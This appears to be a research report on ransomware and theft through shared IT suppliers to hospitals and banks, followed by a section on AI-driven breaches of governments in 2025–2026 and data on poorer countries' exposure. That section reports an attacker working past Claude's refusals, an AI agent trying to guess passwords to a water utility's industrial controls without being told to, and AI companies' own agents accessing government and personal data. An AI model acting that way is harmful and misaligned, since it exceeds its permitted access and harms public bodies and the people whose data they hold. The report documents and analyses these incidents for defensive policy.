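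The Stack reported that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Five radiotherapy centres stopped treating patients, and the HSE arranged urgent care in private hospitals. The attackers released a key that unlocked the files on 20 May, but the HSE still took until 21 September to restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications.

PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, found that the attackers used simple, well-known techniques. Patching was poor across the network, and the first infected computer had not received an antivirus update for more than a year. The HSE had about 15 cybersecurity staff, two of them students, for more than 70,000 devices. Many computers still ran Windows 7 because the national system for sharing X-rays needed an upgrade before it would work with Windows 10. A 2018 internal audit had found servers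 for that system running software that Microsoft stopped supporting in 2015, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

The HSE ran these systems itself, but it also acted as a shared supplier. Many Irish public hospitals, known as voluntary hospitals, are separate legal bodies that used clinical systems the HSE hosted. The network had few internal barriers, so the intruders could move from the HSE into seven hospitals. Other hospitals kept their own computers running but lost services because the HSE had disconnected the national systems. The shared network spread the damage among the hospitals, as the shared data centre did among the Indonesian agencies.

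Two connected organisations, Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health, had network monitoring services that raised the alarm in time to block the ransomware. The department had tendered for its monitoring at a cost of €61,000 over three years. It spent about €650,000 dealing with the attack, while the much larger HSE spent €51 million in 2021 alone.

The HSE had warnings too. Beaumont told it about malicious activity two days before the encryption, and the HSE's own antivirus supplier emailed it about unhandled threats the next day, but the HSE did not start an investigation. An intrusion as fast as the quickest ones in the ARTEX campaign would leave little time for such warnings.

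The €51 million excludes the voluntary hospitals' costs and much of the staff time. Waterford News & Star's *HSE confirms second ransomware attack but 'no evidence' patient data was stolen* gives a later estimate of €102 million. In 2022 the HSE estimated that repair would cost almost €657 million over seven years, or about €94 million a year. The annual figure is nearly half of its 2021 IT budget, which was less than 1% of its total budget.

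The harm to patients is harder to measure. The auditor could not separate appointments lost to the attack from those lost to Covid-19. Some records could not be recovered, and the HSE expected the loss to affect clinical practice for some time.

### Synnovis, 2024

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for more than two million people in London. The laboratory company Synlab owns it jointly with two hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. In June 2024 a ransomware attack disabled almost all of Synnovis's IT systems. The hospitals' own computers still worked, but doctors could not get many of the test results they needed, and family doctors could not order routine tests. Hospitals also had trouble matching blood to patients, so they used more of the blood types that almost anyone can receive. London's stocks ran so low that the health service appealed nationally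 for donors.

The two trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* tracks the rising count of harmed patients. In November 2024 local NHS officials reported five cases of moderate harm and 114 of low harm. Data that Bloomberg later obtained showed two cases of severe harm, which usually means long-term or permanent damage, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm. By June 2025 officials had confirmed harm to 170 patients, according to The Independent. King's College Hospital also linked the attack to a patient's death, in which a long wait for a blood test was one contributing factor.

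This is the best evidence of clinical harm from any of the cases, partly because NHS staff routinely record and grade harm to patients. The totals are probably still too low, since a doctor may never learn that an earlier test would have changed a patient's treatment.

According to Patient Safety Learning, senior people who worked on the response told the Health Service Journal that the system lacked two-factor authentication, a basic measure they believed would have stopped the attack. The attackers might have found another way in, but they would have had to work harder. Shabad (2026), in *Why the NHS cybersecurity culture cannot be audited into existence*, notes that both trusts were working within established NHS security frameworks. They also owned part of the supplier, which should have given them more influence than an ordinary customer. Guy's and St Thomas' declined to comment on cybersecurity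 warnings made before the attack, according to Claims Journal (2024).

The attack cost Synnovis £32.7 million, more than seven times its 2023 profit, according to company accounts reported by Digital Health. Clover (2025) found NHS papers that put the financial damage to the health service at £35.7 million. The two figures may overlap, so the combined cost was between about £36 million and £68 million.

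Synnovis had restored all its services by late autumn 2024, but it needed more than a year to work out whose data the attackers had stolen (Synnovis, 2025). In June 2026, two years after the attack, a hospital trust in Essex confirmed that the attackers had stolen some of its patients' data (Scroxton, 2026, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*).

### Change Healthcare, 2024

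Change Healthcare passes bills from American doctors, hospitals and pharmacies to insurers. It handles about half of all US medical claims and serves some 5,500 hospitals and 33,000 pharmacies, according to Holland & Knight's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). In February 2024 attackers entered through a remote-access portal without two-factor authentication, which the system at Synnovis also lacked. CyberInsider reports that they moved through the network for nine days before deploying ransomware. Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, paid a ransom of $22 million.

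Hospitals could still treat patients, but many could not bill for the treatment. Nixon Peabody (2025) describes how the outage caused a cash crisis for providers that depend on regular insurance payments to cover wages and supplies. Suppose a clinic spends $1 million a month, holds $500,000 in cash and gets all its income from insurers. If payments stop, it will run out of money in about two weeks, even if it is profitable and the insurers eventually pay every bill.

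The evidence of clinical harm is weaker than in London. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, and about three quarters reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. The survey did not count injured patients, and hospitals that wanted government help had a reason to stress the damage.

UnitedHealth put the total impact of the Change Healthcare attack at $2.457 billion in the first nine months of 2024, according to the HIPAA Journal, cited by Krebs on Security (2024). The ransom was less than 1% of that. Change Healthcare's final count of people affected by the data breach was 192.7 million, more than half the US population, according to *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million* (Becker's Hospital Review).

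### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

The best-known bank theft of this kind began in the own network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. In February 2016, thieves used the bank's computers to send false payment orders through SWIFT, the messaging network that connects banks worldwide. The orders went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps some of its reserves. Fortune (2016) reports that the thieves tried to take nearly $1 billion.

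The thieves moved $101 million. A bank in Sri Lanka received $20 million and returned it, and the other $81 million went to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila, according to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025). Much of the money in Manila disappeared through casinos. The Philippine authorities later recovered $15 million, The Daily Observer reports, so about $66 million is still missing.

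In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, but it cannot enforce the order unless the Philippines cooperates. By August 2026 Bangladeshi police had not submitted their report on the theft.

### C-Edge, 2024

C-Edge Technologies runs banking software for many of India's cooperative and regional rural banks. Two much larger organisations, the State Bank of India and Tata Consultancy Services, own it. In July 2024 ransomware struck some of its systems. KPMG (2024) thought the attack probably started with a misconfigured server and had mainly hit Brontoo, a company that worked with C-Edge.

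The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's retail payment systems, announced on 31 July in *Interruption in retail payments* (2024) that it had cut C-Edge off to stop the attack from spreading. Customers of nearly 300 banks could not withdraw money from cash machines or pay by phone. NPCI reconnected C-Edge the next day, after an outside auditor had checked the remaining systems. The Hindu's *Customers at several small-sized banks affected* reported that some customers had had problems for two days before the announcement, but that nobody had lost money.

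The 300 banks were a fifth of India's small cooperative and rural banks, according to Reuters' *Small Indian banks back online after ransomware attack, payments authority says*. But they handled only about 0.5% of the country's payments by volume (Kirui, 2024, *India's Cybersecurity Crisis*). A regulator that looked only at payment volumes would have seen a small problem, even though people in villages whose only bank used C-Edge could not get cash.

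### C&M Software, 2025

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks and payment companies to the central bank's payment system. On 30 June 2025, thieves used it to take money from accounts that these institutions hold at the central bank to settle payments with each other. C&M's commercial director said the thieves had used fraudulent client credentials, according to teiss, so they did not need a software vulnerability. An outsourced worker confessed to selling a login and password for R$15,000 (less than $3,000), Pati and Hessel (2025) report.

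LACNIC (2025), the internet registry for Latin America, cites a preliminary central bank estimate that R$800 million was stolen from eight institutions. Other estimates ranged from R$400 million to R$3 billion. The largest known victim, BMP, reportedly lost R$400 million and recovered R$160 million within days, but police said BMP had reported a loss of R$541 million in its complaint.

The thieves took more than 50,000 times what they paid the worker, based on the central bank's estimate. Cheaper AI-written exploits would have made little difference to this attack because the bribe was already cheap. A limit on unusual transfers would have helped more than faster patching.

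The central bank disconnected C&M and let it resume service two days later, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers steal $140M from Brazilian central bank reserve accounts via partner breach*. The stolen money came from the institutions' settlement accounts, not their customers' balances.

### Why small institutions pool their systems

Small hospitals and banks have good reasons to share a supplier despite these failures. Keeping one security analyst on duty at all hours takes about five full-time staff. At $20,000 a year each, they would cost a small bank $100,000 a year. If 300 such banks shared a supplier that could watch all their systems with 30 analysts, each bank would pay $2,000. The supplier could also afford better analysts and patch every bank's software at once.

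Sharing a supplier can also make the average bank safer. Suppose each of the 300 banks has a 2% chance of a serious outage in any year if it runs its own system. On average, six banks will have an outage each year, usually at different times. If they all share a better supplier with a 1% chance of an outage, the average falls to three. But all 300 banks will go down together about once a century, and their customers won't be able to turn to the bank in the next town. The 1% may also rise as attacks become cheaper, because a shared supplier is a more profitable target than any one bank.

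London's hospitals coped partly because laboratories that did not depend on Synnovis took over some of its work for about three months. NHS England thanked them for this "mutual aid" in its *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. If every laboratory in the region had used Synnovis's systems, none of them could have helped. PwC found that the parts of the Irish health service that still used paper records had arguably coped best, although it did not recommend staying on paper.

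An institution may not know how many suppliers it shares. India's small banks had chosen C-Edge, but the attack mainly hit Brontoo, and many of the banks probably had no contract with Brontoo. Attacks on other companies have also disrupted the HSE since 2021. In June 2026 some HSE staff lost email and internet access after a ransomware attack on a company that held HSE data (Maguire, 2026, *HSE computer systems down after cyber attack on third party*). A month later the HSE stopped issuing some medical cards because of an attack on the company that printed them (The Irish Times, 2026, *HSE pauses issuing some services, including medical and long-term illness cards*). The HSE could not have prevented either attack by improving its own network.

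Wealthy financial centres have shared suppliers too. Punjab National Bank (2025) lists a January 2024 ransomware attack that put EquiLend, a Wall Street company that handles securities loans, out of action for two weeks.

### Who bore the losses

| Case | Who lost service | Who lost money | Who got money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Patients and staff across the country | The HSE and other public bodies | About 620 people who sued, reportedly offered €750 each |
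| Synnovis | Patients of London hospitals and family doctors | Synnovis and the NHS | No payments reported |
| Change Healthcare | Hospitals, doctors and pharmacies sending claims | UnitedHealth, and providers waiting for payment | Providers received loans, which they had to repay |
| Bangladesh Bank | No wide outage reported | The central bank | The central bank recovered about $35 million of $101 million |
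| C-Edge | Customers of nearly 300 small banks | No theft reported | No payments reported |
| C&M Software | Institutions that used it to make payments | Eight institutions, by an early estimate | BMP recovered at least R$160 million |

In Brazil, the institutions lost the money and their customers' deposits were safe. Patients in Ireland and London had no such protection, because a hospital can't bear the harm of a delayed cancer operation for the patient. Compensation for stolen data was also small and rare. The HSE notified 90,936 people that the attack had affected their data, and fewer than 1% of them have reportedly been offered €750 each, plus €650 towards legal costs, according to RTÉ. The offers would cost the HSE about €870,000 in total, which is too little to change how a €22 billion organisation plans its security.

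### Why banking recovers faster

A payments authority can disconnect a supplier within hours and reconnect it after checks. Most customers can make the delayed payments later, although a family without cash may suffer in the meantime. Hospitals can't stop working while an auditor checks every server. When Ireland disconnected its health IT systems, patients still needed blood tests and radiotherapy throughout the four months of recovery.

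Banks can also recover some stolen money, because each transfer record names the receiving account and investigators can ask that account's bank to freeze the funds. This works best when one authority supervises everyone involved. BMP recovered a large sum inside Brazil within days, while Bangladesh Bank has spent ten years pursuing money that crossed a border.

Banks must hold capital, which can absorb losses such as thefts. Hospitals usually have no such requirement, and many have thin margins. A hospital that saves 2% of its annual income would need six months of savings to cover a loss equal to 1% of that income, leaving nothing for new equipment during that time.

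Health regulators also tend to act after the damage. In June 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its final decision on a ransomware attack that had hit a hospital laboratory more than seven years earlier, in 2018. The commission had examined the HSE's security and contracts with service providers. By contrast, India's payments authority required an auditor's report before letting C-Edge reconnect, which gave C-Edge a reason to cooperate immediately.

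### Rules for shared suppliers

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules for banks. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial institutions to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to consider whether they rely too heavily on any one of them. Contracts for important services must include rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it.

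European supervisors can also inspect suppliers that they designate as critical, and can fine those that do not comply up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including Tata Consultancy Services, which co-owns C-Edge. But a company the size of C-Edge would probably not qualify in Europe, because the banks that depended on it would handle too small a share of the financial system's business. Its customers would have to enforce their contracts themselves.

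EU hospitals come under NIS2, a broader cybersecurity directive. It requires them to manage risks from suppliers, but it lacks DORA's detailed contract terms and joint European inspections. Legal duties do not guarantee good security: the HSE was subject to an earlier version of the directive in 2021, when PwC found that its cybersecurity maturity was "very low".

Some poorer countries have comparable rules for banks, but the rules have gaps. The Reserve Bank of India issued detailed directions on outsourcing IT in 2023, a year before the C-Edge attack. As issued, they covered commercial banks and larger urban cooperative banks but not the rural banks that C-Edge mostly served. Exempting small banks saves them paperwork but leaves those with the least bargaining power to negotiate with suppliers alone.

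Brazil responded quickly to the C&M theft and others that followed. In September 2025 its central bank capped single transfers at R$15,000 for institutions that connect through suppliers like C&M, until they and the suppliers met stricter controls. It also required the suppliers to hold at least R$15 million in capital. Stealing R$800 million under that cap would take more than 53,000 transfers, which would give the central bank many more chances to notice the theft. The capital requirement keeps out companies that can't afford basic security, though it would not cover a theft of that size.

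Poorer countries may find it harder to enforce rules like these. Ghana's central bank has had a cybersecurity directive for banks since 2018, but a directive achieves little without inspectors who can check technical work. A foreign supplier may also care less about losing a small market than about losing Europe, where DORA's fines depend on worldwide turnover.

Banks in poorer countries get some help from SWIFT, a private network. After the Bangladesh theft, SWIFT set compulsory security controls for all its customers and required them to confirm each year that they comply. Other banks can check a customer's answers before trusting its payment orders, so a bank that ignores the controls may lose business abroad. Hospitals face no equivalent pressure, because they can treat patients without belonging to any international network.

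## Whom have AI-driven attacks hit since late 2025?

Since late 2025, attackers have used AI to do much of the work in breaches of governments and companies on at least four continents. It is often hard to tell how much the AI did. The best evidence is a record of the attacker's requests to a model, which researchers or AI companies have for a few cases. More often, officials infer AI use from the speed of an intrusion, although a skilled team with ordinary automated tools can also be fast.

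### Mexico, December 2025 to February 2026

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into Mexican public bodies and copy hundreds of millions of records. The Israeli security company Gambit Security came across the attacker's conversations with Claude on the open internet, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026).

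The best figure for how many organisations the attacker breached is nine, from Gambit's full report of 10 April, because it is Gambit's latest count and the report names every organisation. The nine are the eight that Claims Journal named in February and Mexico City's health department. Other reports gave higher counts. A few days after Claims Journal, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) counted at least ten agencies including a financial institution, while Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten agencies plus a financial institution. Gambit's final list does not include a financial institution.

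The attacker took 195 million taxpayer records from the federal tax authority and about 220 million records from Mexico City's civil registry, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of the full report. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many people must appear more than once. Some of the smaller thefts could do more harm to each person affected. Jalisco's state government had 50,000 patient records stolen, along with the records of 17,000 victims of domestic violence.

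The logs contain 1,088 instructions from the attacker, which led Claude to run 5,317 commands on the victims' systems. Claude generated about 75% of the commands the attacker ran remotely. GPT-4.1 processed data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and produced 2,597 reports on them, a job that would normally need several analysts. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker was running code on a government server about 40 minutes after the first refusal. Gambit's full report describes a single operator. Gambit had earlier suspected a group of fewer than five people, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

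Anthropic and OpenAI said they had banned the accounts involved, though OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's requests. The Mexican authorities have confirmed much less. The tax authority checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026). The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and Jalisco denied that anyone had breached it. Gambit announced $61 million in funding on the day it published its first findings, so it had a reason to want attention. But it also shared its evidence with Dragos, whose *AI in the Breach* describes an analysis of more than 350 files from the intrusion into Monterrey's water utility. The use of AI is therefore well documented, but the estimate of how much data was stolen rests mainly on Gambit's account.

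SOCRadar lists unsupported systems among the causes of the breach, and the attacker prepared exploits for 20 published vulnerabilities. Monterrey's water utility held out better than the other victims. The attacker took some of its purchasing records but failed to get much further, which SOCRadar attributes to better patching, maintenance and password practices. The AI also found a link to the utility's industrial control systems, without being told to look for one, and tried to guess the password. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that this failed. The same attacker, using the same models, got further at the federal tax authority. The attacker may have tried harder there, but the comparison suggests that maintenance can matter more than an organisation's size or budget.

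### Taiwan, July 2026

In early July 2026, AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems. Another Israeli security company, Dream, found the attackers' working files and described the operation in August, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Up to eight agents worked at once, in 12 waves over about four days. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked the passwords of 85 employees and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. All but one of the 85 accounts also gave access to other internal systems without further proof of identity.

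Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack but did not confirm that it was fully autonomous. It described a mix of conventional hacking and AI agents, and said the agents made the operation fast, cheap and large. An outside security specialist quoted by SecureWorld thought people had chosen the initial targets and objectives. Neither Dream nor Taiwan has said who was responsible, though Dream thinks the attackers' notes suggest a Chinese-speaking operator.

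The known weaknesses can occur in software of any age. They included predictable passwords, testing features that developers had left switched on and badly configured login checks. The ministry said the agents had used test and backup systems to reach other systems. The agents also scanned the government's IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, but SecureWorld does not report that they got into any.

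### What Anthropic found in its own records

*Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), from the South African research organisation Institute for Security Studies, describes how attackers used AI agents against a North African government's technology authority. The breach became public because the attackers had used Anthropic's Claude. The original source is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which does not name the country. Anthropic attributes the intrusion to a suspected Russian state-linked group whose main targets were Ukrainian and other European organisations.

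The group used stolen log-in details to enter the authority's systems and took over the server that managed the authority's accounts. It then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic says the group used AI at every stage of its operations, under human direction, but does not say which steps AI carried out in this breach. The country is unnamed, so nobody can compare Anthropic's account with an official one.

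The same report has the clearest examples of AI-driven attacks on shared suppliers. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, breached an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did "nearly all of the work". A breach of another such provider reached thousands of customer organisations. In a third case, the criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. Anthropic names neither the suppliers nor their customers, so it is unclear how many were public bodies.

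Anthropic is a good source on how attackers used AI because it can examine the instructions they gave its models. But it chose to report its most notable cases, and it can't see attackers who use other companies' models or run their own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 targets around the world and succeeded with a few.

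By October 2026, attackers were also using AI against large numbers of companies at once. AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm machinery maker Deere, for about $5,000 in AI usage, according to TechCentral's *This is what an AI-run hacking spree looks like* (2026). That is less than $50 per company, but it excludes the attackers' time, and a profitable attack takes more than breaking into a website. Another AI-powered campaign stole 50,000 passwords, access keys and other secrets from 400 organisations, according to *AI-powered hacks cripple government services* (Cimpanu, 2026).

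### When an AI company's own agent breaks in

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had hacked a national healthcare database. He called it the first known case of AI hacking a government network, according to CNN's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026). Attackers had already used AI against Mexico and Taiwan, so his description is accurate only if he meant an agent that no outside attacker controlled.

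OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had entered websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (Gibson, 2026, *More rogue AI attacks reported*). India's cybersecurity agency said that agents from several AI companies had accessed personal and confidential data at Indian organisations during research and testing (Whitehead, 2026, *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*).

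AI's role is certain in the incidents that OpenAI confirmed. But the agents involved did not belong to criminals or spies, so these incidents are poor evidence of whom attackers choose to target.

### The PHP flaws of 21 October

AI can also interrupt public services by finding a software flaw. PHP is a free programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released urgent patches for two critical vulnerabilities that could, in some conditions, let an outsider run code on a server. Researchers at security companies had used AI to help find the vulnerabilities, which had reportedly gone unnoticed for more than a decade, according to Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026).

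Finland suspended its online government services that day. The Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own website, and Oxford City Council in England did the same as a precaution. *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (Reuters, 2026) reports that government sites also went offline in France and Denmark, and that hackers were exploiting the flaws. Canadian government sites went offline too (Washenko, 2026, *Government websites in the EU and Canada taken offline over PHP vulnerability*).

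These governments took their sites offline to avoid a possible breach. A researcher quoted in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) warned that with AI "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale". If that is right, leaving a site online during patching is risky even when the work takes only a few hours.

The flaws were old, but PHP has active developers, so websites on supported versions could install the patch and reopen. If the ministry's benefits portal ran on an unsupported version, the ministry would have had to leave it exposed or close it until somebody rewrote it. The ministry might not know it was affected, because PHP is built into many other products. Dane Knecht, technology chief of the internet company Cloudflare, expects AI to keep finding such flaws in widely used software and has called for governments and software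 maintainers to agree on how to respond.

### Black October and the weeks after it

Security specialists call October 2026 "Black October" after a series of breaches they attribute to AI tools. Several governments did not disclose attacks until November, and they differed in how confidently they described AI's role.

The European Commission said it had been dealing with an AI-assisted attack that it first detected on 22 October. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) reports that several applications closed temporarily and that most were back by 19 November. The attack came to light the day after the PHP announcement, but ABC News does not report a connection.

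Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, took its online services down on 26 November. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that it had been "an AI-enabled attack". His office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). Nobody has said publicly how the attackers got in, or whether AI ran the intrusion or helped people who did. The services were still down on 1 December, but payments continued. The department said it had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some affected systems held personal data.

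Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November, shut the system down and restored it three days later. The foreign minister, Anita Anand, said the activity "appears to be" the result of threats using AI tools. The government at first would not say whether anyone had stolen data, but then confirmed a theft and said the breach had affected about 125,000 documents, according to the Associated Press's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). The documents may be sensitive because the system issues permits for products including nuclear reactors, according to The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026).

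CISA's alert about agentic offensive frameworks did not name the American public bodies that attackers had hit. Greig lists breaches that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture disclosed within a few weeks, and others at the CIA, the FBI and the federal courts. CISA has not said which of these, if any, involved the frameworks, so some or all of them may not have been AI-driven.

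The evidence about banks is thinner. Greig links to a Wall Street Journal report that hackers had used a Chinese AI tool against banks in South Korea. Ghana disclosed an attack on its financial system on 30 November. Greig mentions it next to AI-assisted attacks elsewhere but does not say that AI was involved. Cimpanu reports that Ghana lowered its transaction limits after the attacks, much as Brazil did after the C&M theft.

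### Were the systems old or outsourced?

| Victim | Best public evidence that attackers used AI | Old system? | Supplier's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican public bodies | Logs of conversations with Claude | Some were unsupported | None reported |
| Taiwanese government | Attackers' files, and the digital ministry's confirmation | Not reported | Agents scanned suppliers |
| North African authority | Anthropic's records | Not reported | None reported |
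| US public bodies | CISA's confirmation, without names | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| European Commission | The Commission's own statement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| DWP | The prime minister's statement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Canada's foreign ministry | The foreign minister's qualified statement | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| South Korean banks | A press report | Not reported | Not reported |
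| Ghanaian banks | None | Not reported | Not reported |

Of these nine cases, only Mexico's has evidence that unsupported systems helped the attackers, and none has evidence that a supplier let them in. This only slightly weakens the case that outsourced legacy systems are especially exposed, because most of the victims have disclosed almost nothing about their systems. DWP's statements so far, for example, don't show whether its database is two years old or forty. Governments often have good reason to withhold such details while intruders may still be inside, but researchers will need them later.

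In Taiwan and North Africa, the attackers relied heavily on passwords and other login details, so replacing old software would not necessarily have stopped them. Two-factor authentication might have, and it is usually much cheaper than a new system.

### What 16 security companies saw

A Reuters survey of 16 companies in incident response, technology and insurance gives a broader view than the individual cases. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the figures.

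| Company | Change reported | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Five times as many calls from regular customers | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks | October 2025 |
| Wiz | Three times as many requests to investigate | Not stated |
| Cisco | More than twice as many incidents | Average for 2026 |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | About two thirds more incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period |
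| LevelBlue | 60% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | No change in incidents | October 2025 |

Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Microsoft also reported increases but gave no percentages.

The largest increases are mostly in calls and requests, which are a poor measure of breaches. If a victim calls three firms before one agrees to help, one breach produces three requests. Counts of incidents that firms handled are a better measure, but they can understate a surge because a firm with no free staff can't take on more cases. Most of the increases in those counts are between 27% and 72%.

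All 16 firms sell protection, help or insurance and could benefit from alarm, so those that saw no rise are a useful check. Sophos handled no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, so the average case took more work. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, was wary of the idea that hackers using AI were overwhelming defenders. If 10 of every 100 incidents used to be severe and a 41% rise consisted only of minor ones, 10 of every 141 would now be severe. Cheap, automated attempts that mostly get no further than a first foothold would produce this pattern.

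The survey can't show how much of the rise AI caused. Firms compared October with different periods, and customers may have reported more suspicious activity because the news had frightened them. But most of the firms saw a rise in the same month that official agencies were dealing with attacks by AI agents, so AI probably caused at least part of it.

### Who gets help when responders are full

On 29 October Sygnia, an Israeli incident-response firm, ran out of staff for new cases. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, said it turned away as many victims that day as it had from January to June. Palo Alto Networks described an "acute capacity crunch" across the industry. Firms can't expand quickly, because an inexperienced responder may destroy evidence or miss an intruder who is still inside.

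When responders cannot help everyone, victims without a retainer may be the ones turned away. Many responders sell retainers, which are contracts that guarantee help in return for a regular fee. Suppose a firm can handle 20 cases a month, and in a normal month it gets 12 from retained customers and 6 from new victims. If both numbers rise by two thirds, the retained customers fill all 20 places and the firm turns away all ten new victims, though its retained customers may not notice any shortage.

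There is little evidence about who is refused, and nobody has shown that responders turn away hospitals, public bodies or victims in poor countries more often than others. The victims Segal described turning away on 29 October included an American firm facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies. All were businesses, and some could presumably have paid well, so money alone did not get them help. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) also describes the shortage but does not break down refusals by country or sector.

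A ministry that runs a benefits portal may wait longer than a company for help after an attack. If it has no retainer with an incident-response firm, the firm would treat it as a new victim. It might also have to complete a purchasing procedure before hiring anyone, and a company could take the last free place while it did. American agencies can call on CISA without a commercial contract, but countries with a small national response team, or none, have to find help elsewhere.

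Criminals ran short of staff as well. Segal said that when the American firm decided to pay its ransom, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Breaking in had apparently become so easy that the gang had more victims than it could negotiate with. If so, a shortage of labour still limits what gangs can earn, but it no longer protects organisations from intrusion, and a clinic would still be locked out of its files while the gang was too busy to negotiate.

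### Rich and poor victims

Six of the nine victims in the table of cases are in rich countries or, like the European Commission, serve them. The other three are in Mexico, Ghana and the unnamed North African country, which are poorer. Well-funded governments with national cybersecurity agencies have also lost data or had to close services, which counts against the idea that cheaper attacks reach poor countries first.

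But the list includes only breaches that someone made public. The British, Canadian and European authorities announced their own. A foreign company revealed the Mexican breach, which some of the victims still deny, and Anthropic revealed the North African one. If the attackers in those last two cases had run an open-weight model on their own computers and kept their files private, both breaches might have stayed secret. South Africa, one of Africa's richer countries, still lacks the state cybersecurity coordination centre it promised a decade ago, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Countries with less capacity are probably missing more breaches.

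Six of the known victims are in rich countries and three are in poorer ones. If rich countries disclosed more than twice as large a share of their breaches, the poorer countries would have had more breaches in total. Nine cases are too few to estimate the real ratio, and journalists are also more likely to report a breach in London or Ottawa than one in a small African capital. The Institute for Security Studies cites an Interpol warning that AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa, but that figure covers all types of cybercrime, so it can't be compared with this list of breaches.

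Foreign ministries and defence departments were worth attacking even before costs fell, so breaches there are weak evidence of the effect of cheaper attacks. The companies whose websites attackers breached for less than $50 each are better evidence, as is the rise in minor incidents that Rapid7 reported.

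## Are poorer countries measurably more exposed?

Publicised breaches are a poor guide to which countries are most at risk, because some governments announce them and others don't. Testing the same kind of system in every country gives a fairer comparison. Researchers who did this with government websites found that those in poorer countries were much less secure, although counts of reported breaches suggest that richer countries are more exposed.

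These results can both be true because they measure different things. A country can have many badly maintained servers but few breaches if attackers have little reason to target it. It can also lose a large share of its income to each breach, even if it has few of them.

### A scan of government websites

For *A worldwide overview on the information security posture of online public services*, Silva, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) scanned 3,068 government web domains from all 193 UN member states in December 2022 and January 2023. National officials had given the UN these addresses for their ministries, agencies and online services. The researchers recorded the software and version each server ran, then looked up those versions in the US government's database of known vulnerabilities.

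More than 45% of the domains in low-income countries had at least one known vulnerability, compared with about 9% in high-income countries. The overall figure was just over 20%, which implies about a quarter in middle-income countries. Seventy-two domains had more than 100 known vulnerabilities each. Most of those were in low-income countries, so at least one in six of the low-income domains had that many.

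Rich countries still had slightly more vulnerable domains in total (about 110, compared with 95 in low-income countries) because the scan covered almost six times as many of their domains. An attacker who searches the whole internet for one flaw will find victims in both groups.

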